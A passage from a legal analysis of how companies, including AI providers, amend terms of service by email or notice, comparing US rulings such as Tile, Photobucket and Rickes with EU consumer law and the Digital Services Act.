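A group of people sued Tile, which sells small tracking devices for finding lost belongings, alleging that stalkers had used the devices to follow them. Two of the plaintiffs, Melissa Broad and an anonymous Jane Doe, had Tile accounts under older terms. In October 2023 Tile emailed every account holder under the heading "Updated Terms of Service and Privacy Policy", with a bold blue link to the new text. Tile wrote that anyone who used its apps on or after 26 November would be agreeing to the new terms.

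The email went to Broad's spam folder. She went looking for it in January 2024, found it, and opened the app that month. Doe never saw the email, and in March she downloaded the app to search for her alleged stalker's tracker. The trial judge held that neither woman had accepted the new terms, and that the old arbitration clause was too unfair to enforce against their claims about other people's use of the devices.

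On 3 March 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges reversed this in *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile, Inc* (2026). They reasoned that both women had given an email address when they registered and should have expected updates there. They also found that the email was legible, with a clear subject line and an obvious link, and that it didn't need to list every revision. Tile had given no other notice, although it could have shown a pop-up the next time someone opened the app. The judges concluded that the points about the email outweighed this, so both women were on inquiry notice.

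The judges held that a reasonable company would understand a user who opens its app after such a notice to be accepting the new terms, regardless of what Broad privately intended. They sent both women's claims to an arbitrator, who would also decide which claims belonged in arbitration.

The appeal judges found that the email put Broad on notice regardless of which folder it went to or whether she opened it. They did not consider that she had found it in her spam folder, because Tile had not argued in the trial court that viewing the email made a difference.

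The weakest part of the opinion is in a footnote. In its earlier terms, Tile had promised not to enforce material changes to the arbitration section "unless you expressly agree to them". The judges held that Broad and Doe had expressly agreed, because Tile had stated in the email what would count as agreement and they then did it. But Doe never read the email. If a company can make opening an app count as express agreement by emailing a notice the user hasn't read, the word "expressly" hardly protects the user.

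### Goldman's criticisms and a defence

Eric Goldman criticized the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email*, a post on his blog. He objected that the judges treated a change to an existing contract like a first sign-up and never asked how Tile had said in its terms that it would make amendments. Those terms matter because a user who has read that changes will appear in the app has less reason to look for them in her email. He also called it "a pretty wild claim" that people who give an email address at registration should expect to receive amendments there.

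Goldman pointed out that emails can fail to arrive because an address is no longer used or a server blocks the message. The judges did not say whether a user who never received the email would still be on notice, or whether people are on notice of everything in their spam folders. Goldman considered the court's weighing of three factors against one another new and "dubious". He thought the court could have reached the same result by saying that the email was good enough even if a pop-up would have been better. He also criticized the judges for deciding what a reasonable internet user would do after acknowledging how little evidence there is about what users expect.

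The Tile decision also has a problem with precedent. The judges relied entirely on inquiry notice and cited neither *Douglas* nor *Stover*. In *Stover*, the Ninth Circuit wrote that nothing in *Douglas* suggested that "mere inquiry notice of changed terms is enough to bind the parties". But later in the same opinion the court listed inquiry notice among the kinds of notice that can support assent, so the passage does not clearly rule out the Tile decision.

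The result is still defensible. In contract law, agreement depends on outward conduct, and a customer who throws away her bank's letters unopened can't usually complain that the bank told her nothing. If only opened emails counted, people who ignored their messages would keep the old terms while careful readers got the new ones. Unlike a posted page, Tile's email went to the address each user had supplied, named the documents and the date, and explained which act would count as acceptance. Users had at least 26 days before the change took effect. The judges also said that a mass email would not always be enough.

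This defence is persuasive for an ordinary user with a working address, and it partly answers the spam problem, since the sender can't control the recipient's filter. It is less persuasive for Doe, who came back to the app months later because she feared a stalker. A pop-up then would have reached her with little effort from Tile. The defence explains why an unread email can count as notice, but not why a company should be able to rely on one when it had a more reliable method and did not use it.

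### Photobucket and the dormant accounts

One week after the Tile ruling, Philip Brimmer, a federal judge in Colorado, decided a case about terms that directly concerned AI. Photobucket, an old photo-hosting site, lost most of its users after raising its fees in 2017 but kept their pictures. The plaintiffs said it had more than 13 billion of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Photobucket Can Arbitrate Some Claims in Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2026).

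In 2024 Photobucket emailed these former users to ask whether they wanted to keep or delete their accounts. Anyone who clicked a link, even to delete an account, was shown new terms of use that included consent to extracting biometric information, such as facial measurements, from the photos for AI purposes. Users had 45 days from 22 July to opt out. After that, Photobucket claimed the right to "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" the information, though it says it never pursued the plan. The new terms also had an arbitration clause, which Photobucket invoked when former users sued.

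*Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains the ruling plaintiff by plaintiff. Pierce had accepted the 2008 terms and had not logged in since 2014. Those terms treated "continued use" as acceptance of changes, but the judge held that leaving photos on a site for nearly ten years was not use. He reached the same conclusion about Cumming, who had not used the site since 2013 at the latest. The terms did not bind a fourth plaintiff, Mr Hughes, because he had no account and appeared only in photos that Ms Hughes had uploaded.

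Ms Hughes lost, even though she had last logged in to Photobucket in 2011 or earlier. Its 2006 terms "advised" users to check its website periodically for changes. Brimmer read this as an obligation and held that she had accepted the 2024 terms by not opting out within 45 days. Goldman found no convincing difference between her and Pierce, whose terms also said it was important to review the agreement regularly. California law governed her contract and Colorado law governed his, and she admitted that she received emails about the changes but did not pay attention to them. Goldman thought neither point was enough to explain why a reasonable person would still be checking a photo site's terms 13 years after leaving it.

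His criticism of this part seems right. Advice to check a page is weaker than a duty to check it, and the court in *Douglas* had rejected such a duty. The emails would have been a better ground, since they at least gave Ms Hughes notice that something was happening. But she had not used the site since, so even under the reasoning in *Tile* she would have done nothing that counted as acceptance.

Brimmer kept Ms Hughes's copyright-related claim in court, because Photobucket's arbitration clause excluded intellectual property, and he held that the plaintiffs could not seek damages. He paused everything else until the arbitration ended. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI lawsuits, reports that he closed the case administratively, with leave to reopen it for good cause. The ruling on Pierce and Cumming probably matters more to AI companies, because a company that wants to mine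 old data cannot easily get agreement from customers who no longer use its service.

### Rickes and the unread work emails

In August 2026 three other Ninth Circuit judges considered the case of Scott Rickes, a former manager at the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher, who had sued the company for age discrimination. In 2019 the company had sent four emails to his work address about a new arbitration agreement. Employees who did not opt out within 45 days would be treated as having accepted it. Rickes got a lot of work email and did not remember any of this, and the company's records did not show that he had opened a message or clicked the link.

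In *Rickes v. Thermo Fisher Scientific, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit refused to order arbitration, holding that under California law "silence alone does not constitute assent". The employee's staying in his job after failing to opt out did not amount to assent either.

This is hard to reconcile with the decision about Ms Hughes, which treated missing a 45-day deadline as acceptance, but easier to reconcile with the Tile ruling. Broad and Doe opened an app after Tile had said that doing so would count as acceptance, while Thermo Fisher had asked its employees to accept by doing nothing. Leaving a job to avoid a clause is also a much greater sacrifice than deleting an app. In *When Arbitration Emails Go Unread*, Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) point out that courts are often stricter about arbitration in employment than in consumer cases, but still advise retailers to track who opens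 their notices. However, if Thermo Fisher's lack of evidence that Rickes saw the emails counted against it, the same lack of evidence in Doe's case should have counted against Tile. The *Rickes* judges did not mention the Tile ruling.

### The rulings compared

| Case | How the company announced the change | What the user did next | Did the new terms bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas, 2007 | Posted it | Used the service for four years | No |
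| Stover, 2020 | No notice shown | Visited the website once | No |
| Jackson, 2023 | Email claimed but not produced | Went on working | No |
| Binance, 2026 | Posted it | Traded or held assets | No, for claims from before the change |
| Tile, 2026 | One email | Opened the app | Yes |
| Photobucket, 2026: Pierce and Cumming | Email to former users | Left photos in storage | No |
| Photobucket, 2026: Ms Hughes | Emails, which she admitted receiving | Left photos in storage | Yes |
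| Rickes, 2026 | Four emails | Stayed in his job | No |

The law firm Morrison Foerster says that in recent decisions the "doctrine hasn't changed so much as the scrutiny", and that judges want clearer evidence that users accepted the terms. That description fits most of the cases in the table, but not those involving Tile or Ms Hughes.

The rulings also differ in authority. Later Ninth Circuit panels and the trial courts below them must follow *Douglas*, *Stover* and *Jackson*. The court marked its opinions in *Tile*, *Rickes* and *SimpliSafe* as non-precedential, so lawyers can cite them but other judges need not follow them. It is therefore fairly settled within the Ninth Circuit that posting new terms does not by itself bind a user who doesn't know about the change, but it is still unsettled whether sending an email the user never reads is enough.

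### One policy change, announced in three ways

Suppose the old policy allowed the Ohio developer to score her model's answers, the November text forbids it, and OpenAI closes her account for doing it. If she challenged the closure in a court that applies California law, the result would depend mainly on how OpenAI had told her about the change.

If OpenAI had only posted the new policy, she would probably win on her November scoring, because she had no notice and, under *Douglas*, no duty to keep checking. OpenAI could reply that no new agreement was needed, since she had promised in January to comply with any policies it made available. A judge who reasoned like Brimmer might accept that, but one who followed *Stover* and *Anderson* probably would not, because the promise would then function as an amendment clause without notice. Her position gets worse in December, when she hears of the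 ban. If she looks up the policy, she has actual notice, and a court could well treat her further use of ChatGPT as acceptance.

Now suppose OpenAI had emailed her a month ahead, with a clear subject line, a visible link and a statement that using ChatGPT after 20 November would mean acceptance. She never opened the email and kept using ChatGPT. The new policy binds her under the Tile reasoning. She could cite *Rickes* to argue that delivery proves very little, but unlike Rickes, she did what the sender had said would count as acceptance. OpenAI would probably win if it had kept a copy of the email and a record of sending it to her. It would probably lose if she had stopped using ChatGPT in October and only left her old conversations stored there.

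In the last version, a box covers the screen until she clicks "I agree to the updated Usage policies", which she does without reading. OpenAI would almost certainly win if the text was legible, the link worked and OpenAI recorded the click.

Companies have reasons not to make users click to accept new terms. White & Case's clients complain that frequent notices annoy customers, make a product look unstable and create extra engineering work. For a usage policy, the burden would be modest. If OpenAI had required a click for every entry in its usage policy's changelog, it would have interrupted each user two or three times a year.

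## What can a provider not do by amendment, even with notice?

A company that properly notifies its users of an amendment can still lose in court, because American contract law also limits what an amendment clause can do. Most of the cases again concern arbitration, and some of the limits would help someone who objects to a new usage rule much more than others.

### Promises that a company can cancel

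In most contracts, each side makes its promise in exchange for the other's. If a company makes a promise but remains free not to keep it, courts call the promise illusory and will not hold the customer to whatever she promised in return. Courts have refused to enforce companies' arbitration clauses for this reason, because a company that can drop the clause whenever it likes has not really agreed to arbitrate.

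In *Harris v. Blockbuster Inc* (2009), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas held an arbitration clause illusory because nothing in the terms stopped Blockbuster, a video rental chain, from changing the clause in the middle of a dispute. Blockbuster had never tried to do so, but the judge held that having the power was enough. The company had arranged with Facebook to show customers' online rentals to their Facebook friends. Customers sued under a federal privacy law that provides damages of $2,500 per violation, and Blockbuster asked for arbitration. The customers had clicked a box accepting terms that Blockbuster could modify "at its sole discretion", "with or without notice" and with immediate effect. *Stop Saying “We Can Amend This Agreement Whenever We Want”!* (2009), on Eric Goldman's blog, called this wording industry-standard.

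Giving notice does not solve this problem. John Carey, a former sales representative for the gym chain 24 Hour Fitness, sued over unpaid overtime. The employee handbook required arbitration, and the company could "revise, delete, and add to" the handbook by written notice. The company argued that a change bound an employee only after he had received notice and accepted the change by staying in his job. In *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness, USA, Incorporated*, Judge Prado (2012) wrote for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, that notice and acceptance were necessary but not sufficient. The company could still have announced the end of arbitration and applied the change to a claim already in progress, which gave it an "escape hatch" that its employees lacked.

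Companies can avoid this result by adding a sentence or two to their terms. In an earlier Texas case, the engineering firm Halliburton kept its arbitration programme because it had promised not to apply amendments to disputes it already knew about. In Texas, then, the doctrine mostly affects companies that draft their terms carelessly. Other states may be moving the same way. In *Amending Arbitration Clauses*, Ward (2025) warns of a similar risk after a federal appeals court decision about two credit card customers in Maryland.

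Other courts uphold the company's promise by reading a limit into the amendment clause. Contract law implies a duty of good faith and fair dealing, which bars either side from depriving the other of the benefits of the agreement. The Supreme Court of North Carolina held in *Canteen v. Charlotte Metro Credit Union* (2024) that this duty restricts an amendment clause enough to keep the contract from being illusory. It cited a 1998 California ruling, also about 24 Hour Fitness, that reached the same conclusion. Campbell objects in *Pocket Arbitration!* (2026) that the duty is no real restriction if judges apply it as loosely as they did in that case.

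If an amendment clause does not say whether changes can apply to past disputes, much depends on state law. Texas law assumes that they can, and the promise fails. California law assumes that they can't, so the promise survives but the amendment covers fewer disputes.

The Fifth Circuit has also kept the doctrine narrow. In *Ramirez v. 24 Hour Fitness USA, Incorporated* (2013), a non-precedential opinion, Kimberly Ramirez had slipped and fallen at a gym after signing a membership agreement that released the company from liability for negligence. She argued that the agreement was illusory because the gym could change its policies and rules without notice. The court answered that the *Carey* ruling was "arbitration-specific" and that the release bound only her, so the company had no promise to escape from. It added that a power to change "policies" and "rules" did not extend to the terms of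 the agreement itself. By the same reasoning, an AI provider with the power to edit only its usage policy could not use that power to rewrite its terms of use.

### Terms of a new kind

In June 1992 Bank of America began putting half-page inserts in customers' monthly statements. From then on, either side could insist on taking a dispute to an arbitrator or a court-appointed referee instead of a jury. The bank relied on a clause allowing it to change "any term, condition, service or feature" of an account. Four credit card customers challenged the insert. They lost after a 17-day trial but won on appeal.

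Presiding Justice Phelan (1998), in *Badie v. Bank of America*, reasoned that the customers had agreed only to changes in the matters their contracts dealt with, such as interest rates, fees and grace periods. He called these the "universe of terms". The contracts had no provision on how to resolve disputes, so nothing in them would have led a customer to expect one to be added. He thought the bank had breached its duty of good faith by trying to recapture an opportunity it gave up when it wrote the contracts. It also counted against the bank that it had removed an express power to "add" terms from its recent contracts, and that one of its managers testified that "terms", as used in its application forms, meant rates and fees. The plaintiffs' lawyer said the ruling should protect 12.4 million customers, according to the Associated Press's *Court Rules B of A Clause Unenforceable* (1998).

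*Canteen* shows how broadly a court can interpret this test. Pamela Phillips opened an account at a North Carolina credit union in 2014. In 2020, other customers sued the credit union for charging overdraft fees on accounts that were not overdrawn. In January 2021, it emailed its members an arbitration clause and a class action waiver, which they had 30 days to reject. Phillips did not reject them, and in March she brought her own class action over the fees.

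The judges adopted Phelan's test but ruled for the credit union. Phillips's original contract required any lawsuit to be brought in the credit union's home county. The judges thought this meant the contract already dealt with where to resolve disputes, and that arbitration "simply changed the forum". They also argued that companies need a way to update contracts without cancelling accounts and negotiating again.

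Campbell points out a logical error in this. Phelan held that arbitration was outside a contract with no provision on disputes, but it does not follow that arbitration is inside every contract that has one. A clause choosing a county still leaves the customer with a judge and jury, while arbitration removes both. This criticism seems right, and Phelan had insisted that a customer can give up a jury only in clear and unmistakable words. Phillips eventually got into the class settlement, but the credit union reserved its right to demand arbitration from everyone else.

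The test would rarely stop a new prohibition in an AI usage policy, because a contract that incorporates such a policy already deals with what users may do. It would matter more if a provider used the policy to add a different kind of term, such as a claim to part of a customer's revenue.

### Events before the change

Bank of America wanted its clause to cover "all past and future transactions". Phillips's credit union applied its clause to fees it had already charged. Campbell compares this to applying an increased interest rate to an existing balance, which legal scholars have called a prime example of bad faith.

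In the Binance case, Judge Carter held that a company cannot apply amended terms to accrued claims, meaning claims over past events, if its amendment clause does not mention them. But White & Case note that under the California law he applied, Binance could have included those claims by saying so clearly. According to the firm, Texas law does not allow retroactive arbitration clauses at all. Among AI providers, SpaceXSI already words its choice-of-court clause to cover pending disputes.

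A provider would be applying a usage rule retroactively if it closed an account over something the policy allowed when the user did it, though the provider would probably call the new wording a clarification.

### Very unfair terms

A court can refuse to enforce a term it finds unconscionable. This usually requires both an unfair process, such as a contract the customer could not negotiate, and very one-sided content. Courts often find the process unfair for standard online terms but are reluctant to find the content one-sided enough. *The Shape of Consumer Contracts* (Boyack, 2023) cites a study of North Carolina cases in which the unconscionability argument succeeded only 3.37% of the time.

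An amendment clause is also hard to challenge as unfair, because courts usually judge fairness as of the date of the contract, when nobody knows how the company will use its power to amend. In one California case, a trial judge found an arbitration agreement unconscionable partly because the employer could modify or end it. An appeals court reversed the decision, as Lewis Brisbois reported in *Daily Blast September 26, 2013* (2013). Ramirez lost on this ground as well, because the Fifth Circuit judges thought she had been free to refuse the gym's terms and either join another gym or exercise without one.

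The doctrine once offered more protection against changed terms. Discover Bank issued a credit card in 1986 and added an arbitration clause in 1999. In the resulting dispute, the California Supreme Court (2005) restricted class action waivers in consumer contracts. The US Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* in 2011 that federal arbitration law displaced that restriction.

### The Restatement of Consumer Contracts

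The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, publishes restatements, which set out judge-made law as rules. Courts often follow them but do not have to. The institute's 2024 *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts* has a section on modification.

The Association of Corporate Counsel's *Presentation on Unilateral Contract Amendments* quotes the section from the tentative drafts, under which a business must give the consumer a reasonable opportunity to reject the new term "and continue the contractual relationship under the existing term". The consumer accepts the change by showing agreement or by continuing past the deadline without rejecting it. That would be a large improvement on most AI terms, which let an objector only leave. But the drafts also let a business set its own procedure in the contract, and that procedure may replace the right to keep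 the old term with a right to leave, so a provider could probably satisfy the section without changing much.

The right to reject also depends on customers noticing it. In the Arizona Supreme Court case *Cornell v. Desert Financial Credit Union et al* (2023), a woman twice saw a "Change-in-Terms" banner on her statement but never clicked the link or opted out of the new arbitration clause. Under the draft section, her silence would count as acceptance if the notice was reasonable.

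The project was unusually controversial, as McCoy (2025), one of its advisers, recounts in *Inflection Points in the Drafting of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts*. State attorneys general and consumer groups objected mainly to two other sections. One binds consumers to standard terms if they had reasonable notice and a chance to read them, even if they never read them. The other, on unconscionability, included a test of whether a term influenced enough consumers' decisions for competition to keep it fair. Critics feared that consumers could not afford the expert evidence this test required. Business commentators complained that the text made contracts easier to challenge, and a group of corporate general counsels wanted the institute to abandon the project.

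The institute's members ran out of time at their 2019 meeting after approving only the definitions. They passed a revised text in 2022. The drafters then added a duty of good faith that businesses cannot disclaim and a rule that courts must interpret standard terms in line with consumers' reasonable expectations. Both could restrain an unexpected amendment, but only if the consumer's case reaches a court.

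McCoy criticizes the modification section as "a one-way street" because consumers get no matching power to change the terms. Phillips had made a similar argument in *Canteen*, saying that if silence counts as agreement, members could write to the credit union that it owed them an extra $1,000 a month unless it opted out. The North Carolina judges called this misguided because her contract gave only the credit union the power to make changes. They read the contract correctly, but that does not answer McCoy's question of whether the law should allow such contracts.

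### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices even if the contract is valid. In 2004 it settled a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Gateway had collected customers' personal information under a promise not to share it without their consent. It then rewrote its privacy policy to allow sharing and applied the new version to information it already held. The settlement barred Gateway from applying material changes to previously collected information without customers' consent.

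In a blog post of 13 February 2024, the FTC warned AI companies that they may be acting unfairly or deceptively if they adopt looser data practices and tell consumers only through a retroactive amendment (Phan, Capurso and Ostroff, 2024, *FTC Says Unilateral Policy Changes for AI Product Development Could be Unfair*). It said that AI companies had a strong incentive to do this because they need data and their users have supplied a lot of it. The agency promised to "continue to bring actions", but a blog post creates no new legal duty, and later commissioners can take a different view.

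Anthropic's 2025 decision to train on consumer chats would probably pass this test, since it asked each user and did not use old chats unless users resumed them. Photobucket's plan to extract biometric information from stored pictures is closer to what the FTC had in mind, although the company emailed the pictures' owners. The FTC's reasoning would not easily apply to a ban on a particular use, such as writing campaign letters, because the ban does not take anything that users handed over under an earlier promise.

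### Horton's argument

The law professor David Horton thinks limits of this kind do not address the main problem. *The Shadow Terms* (2010) considers procedural terms, such as arbitration clauses and class action waivers. Horton argues that careful shoppers have no reason to compare terms that a company can replace after they sign up, so the usual defence of standard terms, that a company with bad terms will lose careful shoppers, does not apply. An amendment clause therefore lets a company impose terms on existing customers that it never had to offer in competition for new ones.

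Court rulings can make this worse. When judges strike down a clause, the company drafts another and amends its contracts again, writing for the next judge rather than its customers. Horton calls this a "private conversation" between companies and courts, and proposes ending it by prohibiting unilateral changes to procedural terms.

Bar-Gill and Davis (2010), in *Empty Promises*, agree that consumers underestimate the risk of unilateral changes. But they argue that some changes benefit both sides, so the law should try to separate good changes from bad ones. The North Carolina judges put more trust in competition. They cited the search engine DuckDuckGo, whose traffic rose to 50% above its previous peak after reports that the US government had access to larger companies' servers. Campbell accepts that public attention may restrain companies like Google but says a regional credit union gets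 almost none. AI providers get that attention, but a user who leaves one over its amendment clause will find a similar clause at the next provider.

Horton's argument about shopping applies to usage policies as much as to arbitration clauses, but his remedy does not. A company can nearly always wait for a customer's consent before changing where she may sue, whereas an AI provider can't wait if it discovers that its model is helping people make pathogens. A law that stopped the provider from changing its rules in that situation would be hard to defend.

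### A ban in mid-subscription

Suppose a company in Sacramento sells local candidates an app that writes letters to voters. In January it pays an AI provider for a year's use of a model. The usage policy allows campaign letters, but the provider may change the policy at any time. In June the provider emails its customers that it will ban all campaign content in thirty days, without refunds. The company has no substitute ready and keeps using the model.

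The company would gain little by arguing that the provider's promise was illusory. Customers normally use that argument to escape their own promises, but this company wants to hold the provider to one. If it won, it might recover some money but would still be without the model. A California judge would more likely imply a duty of good faith and uphold the contract.

The policy already listed prohibited uses and the ban only added to the list, so the company would also have trouble arguing that the ban went beyond the amendment power. Its argument would be much stronger if the provider had sold it the subscription specifically for campaign letters. The company could then cite *Badie* and say that the provider was taking back in June what it had given up in January.

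Letters written before the ban took effect would not be breaches. The prepaid months are a harder case. A judge would probably not call the ban retroactive, because it restricts only future letters. But the company could argue, using Campbell's comparison, that the prepaid months resemble an existing balance, because the parties had agreed on the price and the permitted uses before the change.

Judges are less likely to find a term unconscionable when the customer is a business. Illinois courts enforce even arbitration clauses that one business adds with little or no notice, if the other business agreed to such changes in advance, according to Masuda Funai's *Boilerplate Bulletin* (2020). A ban on campaign letters might also protect voters, which makes it hard to condemn as one-sided, but the refusal of refunds is more open to that challenge.

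The Restatement would not help the company, because the company is not a consumer. A retired teacher who used a personal subscription to write letters for a friend's campaign could rely on it. The provider would have to let her keep the old rule or give her a reasonable way to end the subscription, and she could argue that losing half a year's fee is not reasonable. The company's best hope is also a refund, since no court is likely to make the provider allow campaign letters again.

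## What do laws outside the United States require before terms are changed?

American courts mainly consider whether a user agreed to a change, while European courts also consider whether the company was entitled to make it. An unfair term does not bind a consumer in the European Union (EU), even if she clicked to accept it. A consumer organisation can also ask a court to ban an amendment clause before anyone has lost money because of it. The EU makes these rules through directives, which set goals that member states must meet through their own laws, and regulations, which apply directly.

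### A valid reason, notice and freedom to leave

The oldest of these laws is the European Union's *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993), usually called the Unfair Contract Terms Directive. It applies to terms that a business drafted in advance and a consumer had no chance to influence, which include every AI provider's standard terms. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. An annex lists terms that courts may regard as unfair. A court can still uphold a listed term, but its inclusion counts against it.

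Point 1(j) of the annex covers clauses that let a business alter the contract "without a valid reason which is specified in the contract". Point 1(k) covers clauses that let it alter the product or service without a valid reason. Only point 1(j) has an exception for contracts with no fixed end, which lets the business keep a general power to change its terms if it must give reasonable notice and the consumer is free to end the contract. A business altering the product or service needs a valid reason however much notice it gives.

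The EU's Court of Justice read the exception narrowly in *RWE Vertrieb* (2013), a case about gas prices. It held that customers must know from the start why and how prices may change. A company that left this out could not, in principle, make up for it by notifying customers later and letting them leave. Customers also had to be able to use their right to leave in practice, which depended partly on whether they could switch suppliers. An AI user can easily switch providers, but switching doesn't help her if every provider prohibits what she wants to do.

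The directive also affects the argument about clarifications. If a written term is ambiguous, a court in a consumer's case must prefer the reading that favours her, and the annex lists clauses that give the business the exclusive right to interpret the contract. Suppose the developer from Ohio lived in Lyon and trained her model purely as a hobby. If she again argued that her model does not "compete" with OpenAI, a French court would have to agree with her if it was in doubt. The more explicit wording of November 2026 would then change her terms, even if OpenAI called it a clarification.

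When a court finds a term unfair, the rest of the contract normally remains in force. A company cannot avoid the directive by choosing Californian law if the contract has a close connection with a member state. Member states must also let consumer organisations challenge standard terms, so one case can remove a clause from thousands of contracts. Pandit and colleagues cite Loos and Luzak, who thought the terms of Google, Facebook and Twitter were unlikely to pass the directive's test, partly because the companies could change them unilaterally.

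### Two German rulings

Member states may protect consumers more strictly than the directive requires, and Germany does. Postbank, a large retail bank, used to announce changes to its terms two months ahead and treat customers who did not object as having agreed. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations sued. On 27 April 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that the clause allowing this was invalid in consumer contracts. The judges objected that it set no limit on what the bank could change. Postbank could have raised fees or cut services so much that customers in effect had a new contract, which under German law requires a real agreement. Many other banks had used similar clauses, and their customers began to reclaim fees.

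In November 2024 the same court held that a savings bank's customer had not accepted new fees by continuing to use his account for years. This is much stricter than the American decision about Tile, though Tile had announced that opening its app would count as acceptance, while the savings bank had relied on silence. A German judge might find that difference important, but an AI provider would be unwise to count on it.

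The court decided two cases against Facebook on 29 July 2021. Facebook had removed users' posts about migrants as hate speech and restricted their accounts, under terms dating from April 2018. The users had clicked to accept those terms, and the judges treated the click as valid agreement. An American court would probably have enforced the terms on that basis. The judges also accepted that a social network may prohibit lawful speech, but they struck down the rules on removal and suspension because Facebook had not committed itself to a fair procedure. Its terms should have guaranteed that it would tell users about a removal at least afterwards and about a planned suspension beforehand, give them reasons and a chance to reply, and then decide again.

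### Changes to the service itself

A newer law deals with changes to the product. Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the Digital Content Directive, applies to digital services that a business supplies over a period of time, including many free services for which consumers hand over personal data. The business may make the changes needed to keep the service up to the required standard, such as fixing security flaws. It may make other changes only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the business explains the change clearly to the consumer.

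If a change harms a consumer's access or use in more than a minor way, she may end the contract free of charge within thirty days of the change or of receiving notice of it, whichever is later. The business must then refund what she has paid for the remaining time. It must tell her about the change and this right reasonably in advance, in a form she can keep, such as an email. She has no right to end the contract if the business lets her keep the old version, in working order, at no extra cost. The European Union fully harmonised these rules, so member states cannot add stricter requirements like those Germany applies to contract terms.

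When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after complaints. A European subscriber who depended on GPT-4o could have argued that Article 19 entitled her to leave with a refund. She would have had to show that the loss was more than minor by an objective standard, which is difficult when the company can point to a more capable replacement.

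It is less clear whether Article 19 covers a new usage rule, because it applies to changes to the service. If ChatGPT starts refusing to write campaign letters, OpenAI has modified the service. But if ChatGPT still writes them and the usage policy forbids users to ask, only the contract has changed. A court might apply Article 19 anyway, since the rule restricts the consumer's use just as much. Otherwise the consumer would have to rely on the older directive, which does not expressly provide for a refund.

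### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries. Article 14 requires them to set out in their terms, in plain language, any restrictions concerning information users provide, and to inform users of "any significant change" to those terms. It doesn't set a notice period, require a reason for the change or give users a right to leave. The law firm Freshfields, in *DSA decoded #7* (2025), interprets a significant change as one that could materially alter users' rights and obligations or affect their use of the service. It notes that several countries' consumer laws require more, typically consent or an amendment clause agreed in advance.

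Article 14 also requires providers to be diligent, objective and proportionate in "applying and enforcing" their restrictions, with due regard to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. These rights ordinarily protect people from the state. *Using Terms and Conditions to Apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation* argues that Article 14 could apply them indirectly to contracts between platforms and users, if courts interpret it in light of European and international standards. But the wording covers how a company applies its rules and does not expressly limit which rules it may make. A novelist suspended over a fictional bomb plot could therefore use Article 14 more easily than someone who objects to the ban on weapons itself.

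On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports about 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT search for the six months to September. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. These include publishing a concise summary of its terms and offering the terms in the official languages of every member state where the service is available.

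The duty to announce significant changes applies to intermediaries of any size, so it can apply before January. The Commission and OpenAI, in its transparency reports, have treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). A provider that breaks the DSA risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The DSA does not specify whether an unannounced change binds users, though Freshfields suggests that national consumer law could determine this.

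It is unsettled how much of ChatGPT the DSA covers, because many conversations involve no web search. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that the Commission's decision does not appear to separate its functions. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT does a search engine's job even when it answers from its training alone. They also classify it as a hosting service because it stores users' prompts and the custom versions of ChatGPT they build.

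Whether ChatGPT is a hosting service affects what OpenAI must tell a user when it closes her account. Article 17 requires a hosting service that suspends a user over information she provided to state the facts, the rule she broke and how she can appeal. OpenAI seems to accept that at least part of ChatGPT is a hosting service, since it offers a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16, which applies only to such services. Only users of online platforms, which distribute users' content to the public, have the stronger right to an internal complaints system under Article 20.

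The designation does not directly affect Claude or other assistants. But if searching the web makes ChatGPT a search engine, the same reasoning should apply to its competitors, and Article 14 would cover them even if they have far fewer users. Burges Salmon, another law firm, expects providers of assistants with live web search to read the decision closely.

### Business users and pending laws

Apart from the DSA, these laws mostly protect consumers. The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 protects businesses that sell to consumers through online marketplaces and similar services. The marketplace must give these businesses at least fifteen days' notice of changes to its terms, or longer if they need time for technical or commercial adjustments. The businesses may end the contract during that period, and a change that breaks the notice rule is void. The regulation would apply to an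 app store inside an AI assistant, but it probably wouldn't protect a developer who simply buys access to a model.

The fifteen-day rule may not last. The Commission wants to repeal the regulation as part of a package to simplify digital law, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The compromise text of June 2026, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept the repeal. The member states' governments agreed on their position on the package on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still need Parliament's agreement, so the rule remains in force for now.

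A paper in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications, objects that without the rule, business users would lose advance notice of changes and the right to leave because of them. *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (Göhsl, 2026) points out that the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, relies on the regulation's definitions and would need to be amended before the regulation could be repealed.

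*Unilateral Variation Clauses in Professional Platform-User Agreements* calls even the existing protections formalistic and limited. It argues that courts could still borrow principles from administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, to restrain a company that misuses a valid amendment clause. That might help a developer the regulation doesn't cover, but the result would depend heavily on the facts of the case.

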